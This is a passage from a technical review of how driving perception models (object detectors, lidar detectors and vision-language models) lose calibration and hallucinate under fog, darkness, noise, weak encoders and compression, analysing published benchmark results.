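A classifier can clearly give high confidence to a meaningless image within the permitted range. But on all four datasets, the classifiers gave lower confidence to the smoothed noise than to real images, so confidence does not simply rise with distance from the training data. The classifiers were also small, worked on tiny images, and had to choose one of 10 or 100 classes with no background option.

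Overexposure is the closest equivalent on the road, because it also multiplies brightness and clips it at the maximum. At a factor of 8.1, the median for CIFAR-10, about 88% of the values in a noise image end up at the maximum. A scene washed out by low sun keeps more structure than this, so the experiment suggests that glare could be a risk but does not measure its effect.

Fog changes an image in the opposite direction. As the transmission $t$ falls, every pixel approaches the brightness of the fog, and the image approaches a blank one. Once a ReLU network's input is close enough to the blank image to share its region, and if $t$ is the same across the picture, each class total has the form

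$$z=z_{\text{blank}}+t\,c$$

where $c$ depends on the scene. The scene's influence on the score shrinks with $t$, and the score approaches whatever value the network gives to plain grey. Darkness does the same with plain black. Hein's theorem does not show whether that value is high or low.

### Drift towards a constant answer

The second account predicts a cautious value, at least for many classifiers. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that outputs for unfamiliar inputs often move towards a single constant, close to the best answer that a network could give without any input:

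$$f^*=\arg\min_f\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}(f,y_i)$$

Here $y_i$ are the $N$ training labels and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training penalty. For the pedestrian detector, $f^*$ is a score of 0.05, the share of training views that contain a pedestrian.

The team trained networks on eight datasets of images or text. They measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training a simple classifier to tell its examples from the training examples. The more easily the classifier could tell them apart, the closer the networks' outputs usually were to the constant. Unfamiliar images produced features that matched the networks' learned weights less well. The signal therefore weakened from layer to layer until the biases, which do not depend on the image, largely determined the output.

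This is compatible with Hein's theorem. In their mathematical analysis, Kang and colleagues limit the size of the input and vary its pattern, whereas Hein and colleagues keep the pattern fixed and let the size grow without limit.

Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. One network estimated age from photographs of faces, and blurring the photographs moved its estimates towards the constant. Impulse noise, which scatters random bright and dark pixels, strengthened the internal signal and moved the estimates away from the constant, towards higher ages. The team suspects that the network had learned to treat rough texture as wrinkles. Degradations on the road may differ in the same way, because fog and defocus remove texture, while raindrops, falling snow and amplified sensor noise add it.

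An object detector's constant answer, the one it would give if it ignored the image, is close to "nothing here". Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, note that training can include about 1,000 times as many boxes without an object as boxes with one. The constant answer would then be a score of about 0.001 for every box, and the operating threshold would remove them all. Kang and colleagues tested classifiers and models that predict quantities, so applying their result to detectors is an inference, but Oksuz and colleagues provide some support for it. They applied fog, blur, noise and other corruptions to images at three severities and averaged the three highest scores in each image. For the Faster R-CNN detector whose scores they plotted, this average tended to fall as severity rose. They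 credit the large number of background boxes in training with preventing extreme overconfidence.

A drift to the constant is safe only if the constant leads to a safe action. Kang and colleagues demonstrated this with a classifier that predicted the reward for each of eleven choices. Naming the right class out of ten earned 1, naming a wrong one earned −4, and abstaining earned 0. Without an image, naming any class earns −3.5 on average, so the default is to abstain. As noise increased, the network abstained more often. An ordinary classifier trained on the same images had no such default and almost never abstained. A driving detector's default is an empty object list, which leads to a false clear.

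### Five detectors outside clear weather

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from the BDD100K driving dataset. Without further training, they tested the detectors on 490 fog, 1,661 rain, 496 snow and 487 night images from another dataset, ACDC. Three of the detectors are YOLO models, which predict boxes and classes in one pass. The fourth, Faster R-CNN, first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies them. The fifth, DETR, is a transformer, which compares all parts of an image with one another.

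Night caused the largest losses. Each cell gives the result in clear weather and then at night:

| Detector | Car precision | Car recall | Pedestrian precision | Pedestrian recall | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.82 → 0.62 | 0.70 → 0.52 | 0.69 → 0.73 | 0.45 → 0.25 | 0.016 → 0.014 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.85 → 0.76 | 0.76 → 0.55 | 0.74 → 0.78 | 0.54 → 0.32 | 0.020 → 0.014 |
| YOLO11m | 0.85 → 0.69 | 0.76 → 0.60 | 0.75 → 0.74 | 0.55 → 0.36 | 0.021 → 0.014 |
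| Faster R-CNN | 0.48 → 0.18 | 0.81 → 0.69 | 0.35 → 0.31 | 0.59 → 0.39 | 0.202 → 0.256 |
| DETR | 0.40 → 0.18 | 0.76 → 0.61 | 0.34 → 0.35 | 0.55 → 0.31 | 0.438 → 0.579 |

The pedestrian results resemble the case where fog only dims the feature. Precision hardly changed, but recall fell by about 19 to 24 percentage points, so the detectors found far fewer pedestrians but were right about as often when they reported one.

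The other conditions affected the detectors less. In fog, car recall stayed within about two percentage points of its clear-weather value for every detector. In rain, car recall fell by one to four points and pedestrian recall by 11 to 13. In snow, car recall was slightly higher than in clear weather for all five detectors. Yang and Bos similarly found that lidar detectors did better in heavy snow, because the cars in those scenes were easier to find. The fog result may also overstate how well the detectors did. If the labellers drew boxes only around objects they could make out, a car completely hidden by fog would count as neither found nor missed.

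The two datasets differ in more than weather. BDD100K comes from American roads and ACDC from Swiss ones, with different cameras, and buses and lorries look different in the two countries. The clear test images contain about 11 cars each and the ACDC images about 4. Having fewer cars per image lowers precision even if the detector makes the same number of mistakes per image.

The published precision, recall and object counts give a rough estimate of false detections per image. Faster R-CNN's precision for cars fell from 0.48 in clear weather to 0.35 in fog, but its false car detections also fell, from about 9.6 to 6.6 per image. At night they rose to about 12.8. The other four detectors produced fewer false cars per image at night than in clear weather. The fall in precision is therefore weak evidence that darkness created phantoms. The lower counts do not rule out phantoms either, because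 many false detections are duplicate or misplaced boxes around real cars, and fewer cars leave fewer chances for these errors.

Some of the main figures are based on very few objects. Average precision over the four classes fell by 50 to 63% at night, depending on the detector, but for cars alone it fell by 22 to 34%. The four-class average gives 22 trucks the same weight as 2,000 cars, and each YOLO model found just 5 of the trucks.

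It is also unclear which operating threshold Mahin and colleagues used. The standard YOLO software reports precision and recall at the threshold that gives the best balance between them on each test set. If they kept that setting, the software chose the threshold for the night results using the night labels, which a car on the road does not have.

In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) took both day and night images from one dataset, BDD100K, which avoids much of the problem with differing places and cameras. For YOLOv8x, a larger YOLO model, they chose a score threshold meant to miss no more than 20% of objects on clear days. At night the same threshold missed 28 to 36%. Lowering it enough to get back to the 20% limit produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, which means many of the objects missed at night had scored no higher than ordinary background.

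### Which boxes count towards calibration

The YOLO models seem almost perfectly calibrated in the last column of the table, where their ECE never exceeds 0.022 and is lower in all four kinds of bad weather than in clear weather. Mahin and colleagues conclude that the YOLO models' confidence is more reliable than that of the other two. But YOLOv8n's precision for cars fell by 20 points at night. If the ECE covered only the boxes that a vehicle would use, its confidence scores would have had to fall by almost the same amount.

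A simpler explanation is that boxes with scores near zero dilute the ECE, as described earlier. Mahin and colleagues do not state a score cut-off for the ECE, but evaluations of YOLO models often keep boxes with very low scores. Taylor and colleagues kept every box that scored above 0.001. The night figures for YOLOv8n imply about 2,000 detections at the threshold used for precision and recall, or 4 per image. If the software kept the usual maximum of 300 boxes per image, these detections would be 1.4% of the total. Even an average gap of 0.35 between their confidence and accuracy would then add only 0.005 to the ECE. The reported ECE of 0.014 is therefore compatible with severe overconfidence in these detections, but does not prove it.

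DETR's ECE of 0.579 is easier to interpret, because it is too large to come mainly from underconfidence. About 19% of DETR's detections at night were correct across the four classes. Scores that are too low can add at most the share of correct detections to the ECE, which here is 0.19. If the ECE covers the same detections, at least 0.38 of it must come from scores that were too high.

*On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, 2024) argues that calibration tests should include only detections above the operating threshold, because the rest of the system receives only those. The most common procedure measured calibration on boxes that scored at least 0.30, but measured average precision on the top 100 boxes in each image, including boxes with much lower scores. The cut-off could also change which detector looked best. Of five detectors, one had the highest calibration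 error at a cut-off of 0.30 and the lowest at 0.70. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), a paper on detecting people from drones, repeats these criticisms and adds that the usual procedure neglects missed objects.

Kuzucu and colleagues recommend choosing a threshold for each detector and then checking whether its scores match how well the boxes fit the objects. For detections of class $c$ in bin $j$, the error is

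$$\left|\bar p_j^{\,c}-\overline{\text{IoU}}^{\,c}(j)\right|$$

where $\bar p_j^{\,c}$ is their average score and $\overline{\text{IoU}}^{\,c}(j)$ their average overlap with real objects, counted as 0 for a phantom. The overall figure combines the bins as the ECE does and averages over classes. A score of 0.9 on a box that covers half a car then counts as overconfident, whereas a test based on precision alone may accept it as correct. For accuracy, Kuzucu and colleagues use a measure that combines misses, phantoms and poorly fitting boxes.

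Their results also weaken the case that transformers are inherently overconfident. A relative of DETR trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of city streets, had a calibration error of 13.8%. When the team trained it four times as long and on larger images, the error fell to 2.9% and average precision rose from 26.8% to 36.1%. In Mahin's study, DETR was trained with the same learning rate and number of passes through the data as the other models. Its average precision in clear weather was only 0.28, less than half that of the best YOLO model, so poor training could explain much of its ECE.

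### Calibration of 3D and lidar detectors

A detector that places objects in three dimensions has to report distance, size and direction as well as class. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov et al., 2026) tested two such detectors, one using six cameras and the other lidar. It compared original recordings from the nuScenes dataset with corrupted copies, so the places, cameras and objects stayed the same. This removes the main weakness of comparing BDD100K with ACDC.

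The corrupted set contained ten types of corruption at three severities. On average, they raised the camera detector's calibration error from 8.6% to 13.0% and the lidar detector's from 15.5% to 22.5%. A detection counted as correct if its centre was within 2 metres of the real object's. The team gave each class equal weight and averaged the error over twelve thresholds between 0.05 and 0.60, which limits the influence of boxes with scores near zero. The lidar detector's calibration errors were mainly due to overconfidence, at least before corruption.

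The lidar detector was the more accurate of the two on clean data, with a mean average precision of 54.5% against 38.3%, but its confidence scores were less reliable both before and after corruption. The study tested only one detector of each kind, so it does not show that lidar scores are generally less reliable.

Beemelmanns and colleagues also trained the camera detector on recordings from Boston and tested it on uncorrupted recordings from Singapore, where its calibration error was 10.1%. Training on Boston alone gave the detector less data, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 8.6%, but it suggests that a change of city can worsen calibration without any bad weather.

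The averages combine mild and severe corruptions of different kinds. They show that scores became less reliable overall, but not whether a particular corruption, such as snow or missing lidar beams, caused phantoms or misses.

### When phantoms dominate and when misses do

Let $h$ be the share of views with an object in which the detector reports it, and $f$ the share of views without one in which it reports an object anyway. Phantoms outnumber misses when

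$$\frac{f}{1-h}>\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Phantom detections outnumber misses when the phantom rate divided by the miss rate exceeds the ratio of views with pedestrians to views without them. That ratio is 0.053 when pedestrians appear in 5% of views. In fog that makes the detector confuse pedestrians with lamp posts, the rates give 0.20/0.40 = 0.5, so 10,000 views produce 1,900 phantoms and 200 misses. In fog that only dims the feature, they give 0.0015/0.70 = 0.002, and the same number of views produces 14 phantoms and 350 misses. At the same rates, phantoms make up a larger share of errors on a quiet road because more of the views have no pedestrian in them.

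Most of the measured failures are misses. In 2023, Oksuz and colleagues tested a Faster R-CNN model, trained on the nuImages dataset, on BDD100K images. According to the summary by Taylor and colleagues, the model missed 58.1% of objects at its chosen threshold, and 13.2% of its detections were false. That is 581 misses and about 64 false detections for every 1,000 real objects. The test mixed all kinds of weather. It also accepted boxes that overlapped an object by as little as 10%, so it would have counted some badly misplaced boxes as correct.

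Mahin's newer results for pedestrians support the same conclusion. From clear weather to night, misses per 100 real pedestrians rose for all five detectors, and false detections per 100 fell. For YOLOv8n, misses rose from 55 to 75 and false detections fell from 20 to 9. A drift towards reporting "nothing here" would produce this pattern, although the changes of place and camera could have contributed.

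The kind of detector and its threshold can still determine whether missed cars or false ones are more common. At night, for every 100 real cars, YOLOv8n missed 48 and reported 32 false ones, while Faster R-CNN missed about 32 and reported 311 false ones. Faster R-CNN already reported 86 false cars for every 100 real ones in clear weather, so darkness worsened an existing problem.

The type of degradation matters too, and the four ACDC conditions allow a fairer comparison because they come from one dataset and have similar numbers of cars per image. The published figures imply these rates of false car detections per image:

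| Detector | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| YOLOv8n | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| YOLO11m | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 6.6 | 9.7 | 10.1 | 12.8 |
| DETR | 6.5 | 8.6 | 7.8 | 11.3 |

All five detectors reported more false cars in rain and snow than in fog. This fits the difference between blur and impulse noise in Kang's experiment, because fog mostly removes detail, while drops, wet reflections and snowflakes add patterns that can resemble an object. However, the routes were not identical, and the snow and fog sets contain fewer than 500 images each. Four of the detectors reported the most false cars at night, when all five also missed more real cars. This may be because a camera loses detail at night and also picks up noise, headlights and reflections.

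## What a weaker encoder changes

The tests described so far changed the images and kept the detector the same. A detector can also have a weak perception encoder, which extracts less from the same image than a stronger one would. The encoder may have few parameters (the learned numbers that determine its calculations), or it may work on small images. At a third of the camera's full resolution, a pedestrian 60 metres away might span 2 pixels instead of 7.

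An encoder can also be weak because its pretraining, the general training it gets before engineers adapt it to a task, was unsuitable. An encoder that learned to read text may be poor at telling a pedestrian from a post. Engineers can weaken even a good encoder by compressing it to run on a vehicle's computer. Quantisation stores the encoder's numbers less precisely, often in 8 bits instead of 32. Pruning removes parts of the network, and token merging combines similar pieces of an image or video so that later layers have fewer to process.

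### Lost and unused information

Suppose an encoder $E$ produces the same features for an image of a pedestrian, $x_1$, and an image of a lamp post, $x_2$. Whatever calculation $g$ the later layers perform, they must give both images the same result:

$$E(x_1)=E(x_2)\;\Rightarrow\;g(E(x_1))=g(E(x_2))$$

More often, an encoder blurs a distinction without erasing it. A rule from information theory, the data processing inequality, covers both cases:

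$$I(Y;g(Z))\leq I(Y;Z)\leq I(Y;X)$$

Here $Y$ is what is on the road, $X$ is the image, $Z$ is the set of features, and $I(Y;X)$ is the amount of information that $X$ gives about $Y$. The later layers can lose information about the road, but they cannot add any that the features lack. Without new evidence from another sensor or a later frame, the later layers can only guess from what was common in the training data, and a confident guess made this way is an unsupported output.

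An encoder can also keep a distinction in a form that the later layers do not use. Retraining those layers could then help, but it could not restore information the encoder had discarded.

### Trained together or changed afterwards

In a hypothetical set of 100 roadside shapes, 30 are pedestrians and 70 are lamp posts. A strong encoder separates them, and the scoring layer gives the pedestrians scores near 1 and the posts scores near 0. A weak encoder produces the same features for all 100. If it is trained together with its scoring layer, training pushes every score towards 0.30, the share of pedestrians. That score is well calibrated and reflects the uncertainty, but it may still be unsafe, because at an operating threshold of 0.5 the detector would report none of the 30 pedestrians.

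Now suppose that engineers compress the strong encoder after training it, and that lamp posts then produce the features that used to indicate a pedestrian. The unchanged scoring layer still gives those features a score near 1, so the detector reports 70 phantoms along with the 30 pedestrians. Fog had the same effect on an unchanged encoder in the earlier pedestrian example. Compression could also make pedestrians produce the features that used to indicate a lamp post, so that they score near 0.

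Evidence from a dashcam model suggests that compression can make scores misleading. In *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation*, Zhou (2026) pruned a network that predicts collisions from video. When Zhou kept the more important half of the units in certain layers, a clip that led to a collision or near-collision still scored higher than an ordinary clip about 75% of the time. When Zhou kept a random half instead, this fell to 53%, close to chance.

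Pruning changed the calibration of the scores before it ruined their ranking. A threshold chosen before pruning could therefore be wrong afterwards, even for a model that still ranks clips well. A warning system that kept the old threshold would miss more collisions if pruning lowered the scores and give more false alarms if it raised them.

Zhou also merged tokens from neighbouring frames and refitted the final layer. This halved the computation and lowered mean average precision only slightly, from 0.748 to 0.744.

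### Changing the encoder in a vision-language model

The most direct experiments on encoder quality use vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text. In a typical VLM, an encoder turns the image into features, a small connecting layer converts them into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. A later section covers VLMs built for driving.

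Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Priors*, weakened and strengthened the visual side of one such model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. Its encoder is a version of CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. The team used POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a named object is in an image. Half the questions name an object that is there. The table gives the average accuracy over three sets of 3,000 questions:

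| Change | Accuracy | Wrong answers per 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.842 | 158 |
| Noise added to the image | 0.739 | 261 |
| Image downsampled to 112 × 112 pixels | 0.751 | 249 |
| Weaker encoder (CLIP ViT-B/16) | 0.822 | 178 |
| Stronger encoder (SigLIP-SO400M) | 0.864 | 136 |

Accuracy rose and fell with the quality of the visual signal, which is good evidence that the visual side causes some of the errors. Degrading the image reduced accuracy four to five times as much as using the weaker encoder. This would fit the distinction between changing a finished model and training its parts together, but the comparison is uncertain because Xu and colleagues do not give the noise level or state whether they retrained the model after swapping encoders. The three encoders represent each patch of an image with 768, 1,024 and 1,152 numbers, so the team must at least have fitted a new connecting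 layer.

The photographs show everyday scenes, and few resemble the view from a car in fog. LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, and a newer model in the same paper, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged about 0.874 without any changes. The accuracy figures also do not show the confidence of the wrong answers, or how many were phantoms rather than misses.

A second experiment by Xu and colleagues supports a visual cause. They fine-tuned LLaVA on pairs of nearly identical images, one of them altered to make the model answer wrongly. Accuracy rose to 0.881, but reached only 0.849 when they used false captions in place of the altered images. But the fine-tuning adjusted the language model as well as the encoder, so the improvement does not show which of them originally caused the errors.

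Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models*, provide a clearer comparison because they retrained the whole model with each encoder. They used the same 3-billion-parameter language model, training data and image size throughout. Their POPE results imply the following rates of "yes" answers:

| Encoder | Pretrained for | Accuracy | "Yes" when present | "Yes" when absent |
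|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CLIP | Matching images with captions | 87.7% | 81% | 6% |
| SAM | Outlining objects | 80.6% | 86% | 24% |
| Vary | Reading text | 74.2% | 87% | 39% |

With the encoder pretrained to read text, the model reported absent objects more than six times as often as with CLIP, so training the parts together does not prevent these errors. The models may still have given their wrong answers suitably low probabilities, since a model answers "yes" even when its probability is only 0.55, and Wang and colleagues recorded only the answers. The POPE questions also differ from the training data, so scores that were calibrated in training might not have been calibrated on POPE.

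### Whether the encoder or the language model is at fault

In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) mainly blame the language model. They took POPE questions that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly and gave the images to its CLIP encoder alone. To decide whether an elephant was present, for example, they measured how closely CLIP's image features matched its features for the phrase "A photo of a elephant". CLIP was right 83% of the time, so they conclude that the encoder can detect what the full model gets wrong.

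The reported precision and recall make this result less impressive, because they imply that the object was present in about 82% of the cases, and a program that always answered yes would have been right that often. CLIP recognised 98% of the objects that were present but correctly rejected only about 15% of those that were absent. The test suggests that the encoder registers many objects that the full model misses, but it provides almost no evidence that the encoder could have prevented the phantom objects.

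Ren and colleagues also compared LLaVA's answer probabilities with those its language model gave without the image. The divergence between them was 0.46 when LLaVA was wrong and 1.20 when it was right, so the wrong answers depended more on what the language model would have output anyway. But a weak encoder could produce the same pattern. If its features give a likelihood ratio near 1, the image barely changes the language model's initial probability.

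The effect of question wording provides a stronger argument. On the same photographs, LLaVA averaged 81.4% accuracy in one set-up and 64.9% in another that used a different question template. CLIP receives only the image, so its features cannot have depended on the question. The difference of more than 16 points must have arisen after the encoder, and it is larger than any loss in the experiment by Xu and colleagues.

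The remedy in *NoLan* gives the image more weight. For a yes-or-no question, let $m$ be the log-odds of "yes" with the image and $u$ the log-odds without it. The method replaces $m$ with

$$m'=m+\alpha(m-u)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the language model alone gives "yes" a probability of 0.80 and the image reduces it to 0.60. With $\alpha=1$, the correction reduces it further, to 0.36, and the answer changes to no. In the 81.4% set-up, this version raised average accuracy to 84.9%. It cannot help when the image contributes nothing, because then $m=u$ and the probability stays at 0.80. If the features contain misleading evidence, the correction amplifies that too.

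*A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion by testing the parts separately. Given a written list of the objects in each image instead of the image itself, LLaVA's language model answered at least 99% of the POPE questions correctly. CLIP alone chose correctly between a present object and an absent one 83 to 87% of the time. The connecting layer lost little information. Simple classifiers trained on the features before and after it differed in accuracy by less than 2%, with the later features doing worse.

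Jing and colleagues therefore trace most of the errors to the encoder or the connecting layer. However, finding a word in a complete list is easier than judging ambiguous visual features, so their test does not show how the language model handles such features.

CLIP's scores can also understate what its features contain. Oh and Hwang (2025), in *Vision-Encoders (Already) Know What They See*, tested whether CLIP could choose captions that contained no invented objects. When CLIP scored whole sentences, it chose correctly 22.6% of the time on one set of photographs. Averaging the sentence score with a separate score for each noun raised this to 62.2% without changing the image features. Retraining CLIP for the task raised it to 84%, but this changed both the image and text features, so this further gain does not measure how much information the original image features lacked.

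In *SHIELD*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2025) give the clearest example of an unsupported output. They showed LLaVA-1.5 images of random noise, and it often reported cars, chairs and tables. They attribute this to the encoder's bias towards objects common in its pretraining. But they tested the whole model, and the language model might also name common objects when it receives meaningless features.

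These findings would be compatible if later stages often misuse good evidence in clear images and the encoder loses more evidence as images degrade. To test this, researchers could train a simple classifier to detect whether objects are present from the encoder's features, using equal numbers of present and absent objects. If the classifier succeeded where the VLM failed, the fault would lie after the encoder; if both failed, the information was probably missing from the features or badly distorted. Researchers could repeat the test at several levels of fog, before and after retraining, and record confidence as well as answers. This would show when each cause dominates. The experiments above do not combine these steps.

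### Model size and compression in driving

Among ordinary driving detectors, a smaller network is not necessarily much more sensitive to weather. Mahin and colleagues trained the small YOLOv8n and the medium YOLOv8m on the same clear images. In clear weather, mean average precision was 0.602 for the small model and 0.670 for the medium one. Averaged across fog, rain, snow and night, it fell to 0.437 and 0.501. The small model kept 73% of its clear-weather performance and the medium one kept 75%. Each model was trained only once, so the two-point difference could be due to chance.

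Both models also had similarly low ECE. This is expected of encoders trained together with their scoring layers, although low-scoring boxes may have hidden some overconfidence.

Size mattered more in a test with artificial noise and a wider range of models. In *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*, Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025) tested five sizes of YOLO12 on everyday photographs. Medium noise reduced the smallest model's mean average precision by 59% and the largest model's by 27%. Medium blur reduced them by 13% and 12%. The small model's main weakness was noise, which cameras also produce when they amplify a dim scene.

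The same study measured quantisation. Converting the networks from 32 to 16 bits had almost no effect, but converting them to 8 bits reduced mean average precision even on clean images. The published losses imply these values:

| Model | 32-bit, clean | 32-bit, medium noise | 8-bit, clean | 8-bit, medium noise |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Smallest | 0.405 | 0.165 | 0.333 | 0.131 |
| Largest | 0.551 | 0.401 | 0.520 | 0.340 |

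The 8-bit models lost a larger share of their performance to noise than the 32-bit models did, but this was often not the case for blur. *Recti-Q* (2026), a paper on robot perception, similarly reports that a quantised network can become less robust even when it stays accurate on clean images.

The method of quantisation suggests why unusual images could cause trouble. In a common version, the software divides each value $x$ by a fixed step $s$ and rounds it to a whole number:

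$$q=\operatorname{round}(x/s)$$

Engineers choose the step $s$ by running sample images through the network and recording the largest feature value. If that value is 6.35 and the largest whole number available is 127, the step is 0.05. Features of 0.99 and 1.01 then both become 20, so the later layers receive the same value for both. If glare later produces a feature of 9, the software cuts it to 6.35.

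The sample images therefore matter in principle. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) describes a driving system whose designers used 256 random frames from a simulated dataset, chosen to reflect typical driving. Such a sample might contain little severe glare or dirt. Karimov and colleagues replaced half of their 1,000 sample images with degraded copies, which made little difference for most models. For the largest model, it reduced the loss under medium noise from 35% to 28%, but precision on clean images fell from 0.520 to 0.503.

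Training on degraded data may matter more than model size. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes resource-efficient lidar detectors built using both clean and corrupted data. On corrupted test data, their average precision was within 0.74 points of that of full-size detectors retrained on a similar mixture.

Compression can also affect the vehicle's actions. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) tested vision-language-action models (VLAs), which output a driving path or control commands. In some of its driving examples, models compressed with certain pruning methods caused collisions or left the road. These examples do not show whether the encoder or a later part of the model caused the failures.

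Most of these driving and detection studies report average precision, which depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose compression changed every score $s$ to $\sqrt{s}$. The order and the average precision would stay the same, but a false box that used to score 0.32 would now score 0.57 and pass an operating threshold of 0.5. Engineers who compress a detector therefore need to test it again at the threshold the vehicle will use.

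## Driving models that explain themselves in words

Some VLMs answer questions about the road, and driving VLAs often add a sentence explaining the path they output. Overconfidence is harder to see in a sentence than in a list of detections. A detector attaches a score to each box, but "the lane ahead is clear" reads the same whether the model gave those words a probability of 0.55 or 0.99.

### Images and words in one sequence

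A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words represented as lists of numbers. A VLM's connecting layer converts the image features into tokens of the same form, and the language model processes image and text tokens in one sequence (*From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision Language Models*, 2026). According to *Process then Retrieve* (2026), image tokens enter the language model with an organised meaning because the encoder has already processed them, while text tokens acquire theirs layer by layer.

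The model writes its answer one token at a time. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, write the choice of each token as

$$y_t\sim p_\theta(y_t\mid v,x,y_{<t})$$

Here $v$ is the image, $x$ is the question, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far and $\theta$ is the model's learned parameters. The formula always produces a next token. Even if the image carries little information, the question and the answer so far still make some continuations more likely than others.

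NVIDIA, the chipmaker, extended this sequence to driving in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which describes a VLA of the same name. The model works through four parts in order:

$$[\,o_{\text{image}},\;o_{\text{egomotion}},\;\text{Reason},\;\tau\,]$$

The model generates a short written explanation from the car's recent motion and images from several cameras. It then generates a path $\tau$ of 64 points, at ten points per second, from the motion, the images and the explanation. A mistake in the explanation can therefore carry over into the path, but the path may still be sound because it also draws directly on the motion and the images. Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *BLUE* that generated language affected driving on only a small fraction of test routes, but could greatly improve or worsen it there.

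### How expectations from text fill the gap

Suppose a model has written "keep lane because the road ahead is" and must choose between "clear" and "blocked". In its training text, "clear" followed such words 90% of the time. An ideal model would combine this expectation with the image by multiplying the odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{clear}\mid v,x)}{P(\text{blocked}\mid v,x)}=\frac{P(\text{clear}\mid x)}{P(\text{blocked}\mid x)}\times\frac{P(v\mid\text{clear},x)}{P(v\mid\text{blocked},x)}$$

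The last fraction is the likelihood ratio used earlier for sensor readings. If a lorry is standing in the lane, the result depends on how well the camera can show it:

| Image | Likelihood ratio | Probability of "clear" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lorry in clear air | 1/200 | 0.04 |
| Lorry in fog | 1/2 | 0.82 |
| Black image | 1 | 0.90 |

Given the black image, the model returns what it learned from text. Its answer is unsupported, and the printed sentence omits the remaining 10%. Real models only approximate this calculation, and like the detector in the earlier fog example, they may also treat misleading features as strong evidence.

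Researchers call such expectations the language prior. *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (2025) looked for its effect inside ten models, using six benchmarks. In every combination of model and benchmark, the image began to change the model's internal features substantially at a particular layer. How much the features changed from that layer onwards predicted how strongly the model relied on its language prior.

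Leng and colleagues added noise to a photograph of a black banana to show the effect of losing visual information. As the noise increased, the probability of "black" fell and the models increasingly favoured "yellow" and "green", the usual colours of bananas. Noise also made models more likely to report absent objects that were common in their training images or that often appear beside an object in the picture.

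Their remedy works like the correction in *NoLan*, but compares the answer with one based on a noisier copy of the image instead of no image. It raised a combined measure of precision and recall by up to 7.4 points on the POPE object questions. Neither method can help much when the camera image is already close to noise.

### DriveBench and the black images

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether vision-language models' answers to driving questions depend on the image. Its benchmark, DriveBench, has 19,200 frames and 20,498 question-answer pairs. The questions cover what other road users are doing, what they will do next, what the car should do, and how the car's steering and speed will change. The team ran 12 models on clean images and on copies corrupted in 15 ways, including fog, darkness, water on the lens and lost frames. They then replaced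 the images with black ones.

People scored clearly worse on the corrupted images, falling from 47.7 to 38.3 on questions about the surroundings and from 69.5 to 54.1 on questions about the car's own behaviour. GPT-4o's scores barely changed, from 35.4 to 35.3 on the surroundings and from 45.4 to 44.3 on behaviour. Most of the other models also changed little, although InternVL2 fell from 54.6 to 40.8 on the behaviour questions. Another language model scored the answers, with higher scores for good explanations, which the human participants did not write. The size of each drop is therefore more informative than the difference between people and models.

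Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions avoids that problem. These are the percentages of correct answers with clean and with black images:

| Model | Surroundings, clean | Surroundings, black | Behaviour, clean | Behaviour, black |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 | 25.5 | 24.0 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 | 36.5 | 40.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0 | 50.0 | 32.5 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0 | 56.5 | 30.0 | 23.0 |
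| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 | 33.5 | 24.0 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 | 26.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0 | 23.5 | 23.0 | 36.5 |

On questions about the surroundings, four of the seven models lost at most 2.5 points without the image. They still scored well above the 33% expected from random choice, so the text of the questions must have helped them. The text names the camera and the object's position in the picture, and both are clues to how a vehicle is probably moving. LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" under every corruption.

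The behaviour results are much weaker evidence. GPT-4o scored 25.5% with a clean image, and random choice among four answers gives 25%, so degrading the image could hardly lower its accuracy.

Stable accuracy can therefore be a sign of guessing. Suppose the right answer to 60 of 100 questions is "going ahead". A model that uses the image might answer 75 correctly in clear weather and 55 in fog, while a model that always answers "going ahead" gets 60 both times. The second model looks more robust and scores higher in fog. A blank image is a useful control because the second model would still get 60, which shows that its answers don't depend on the image.

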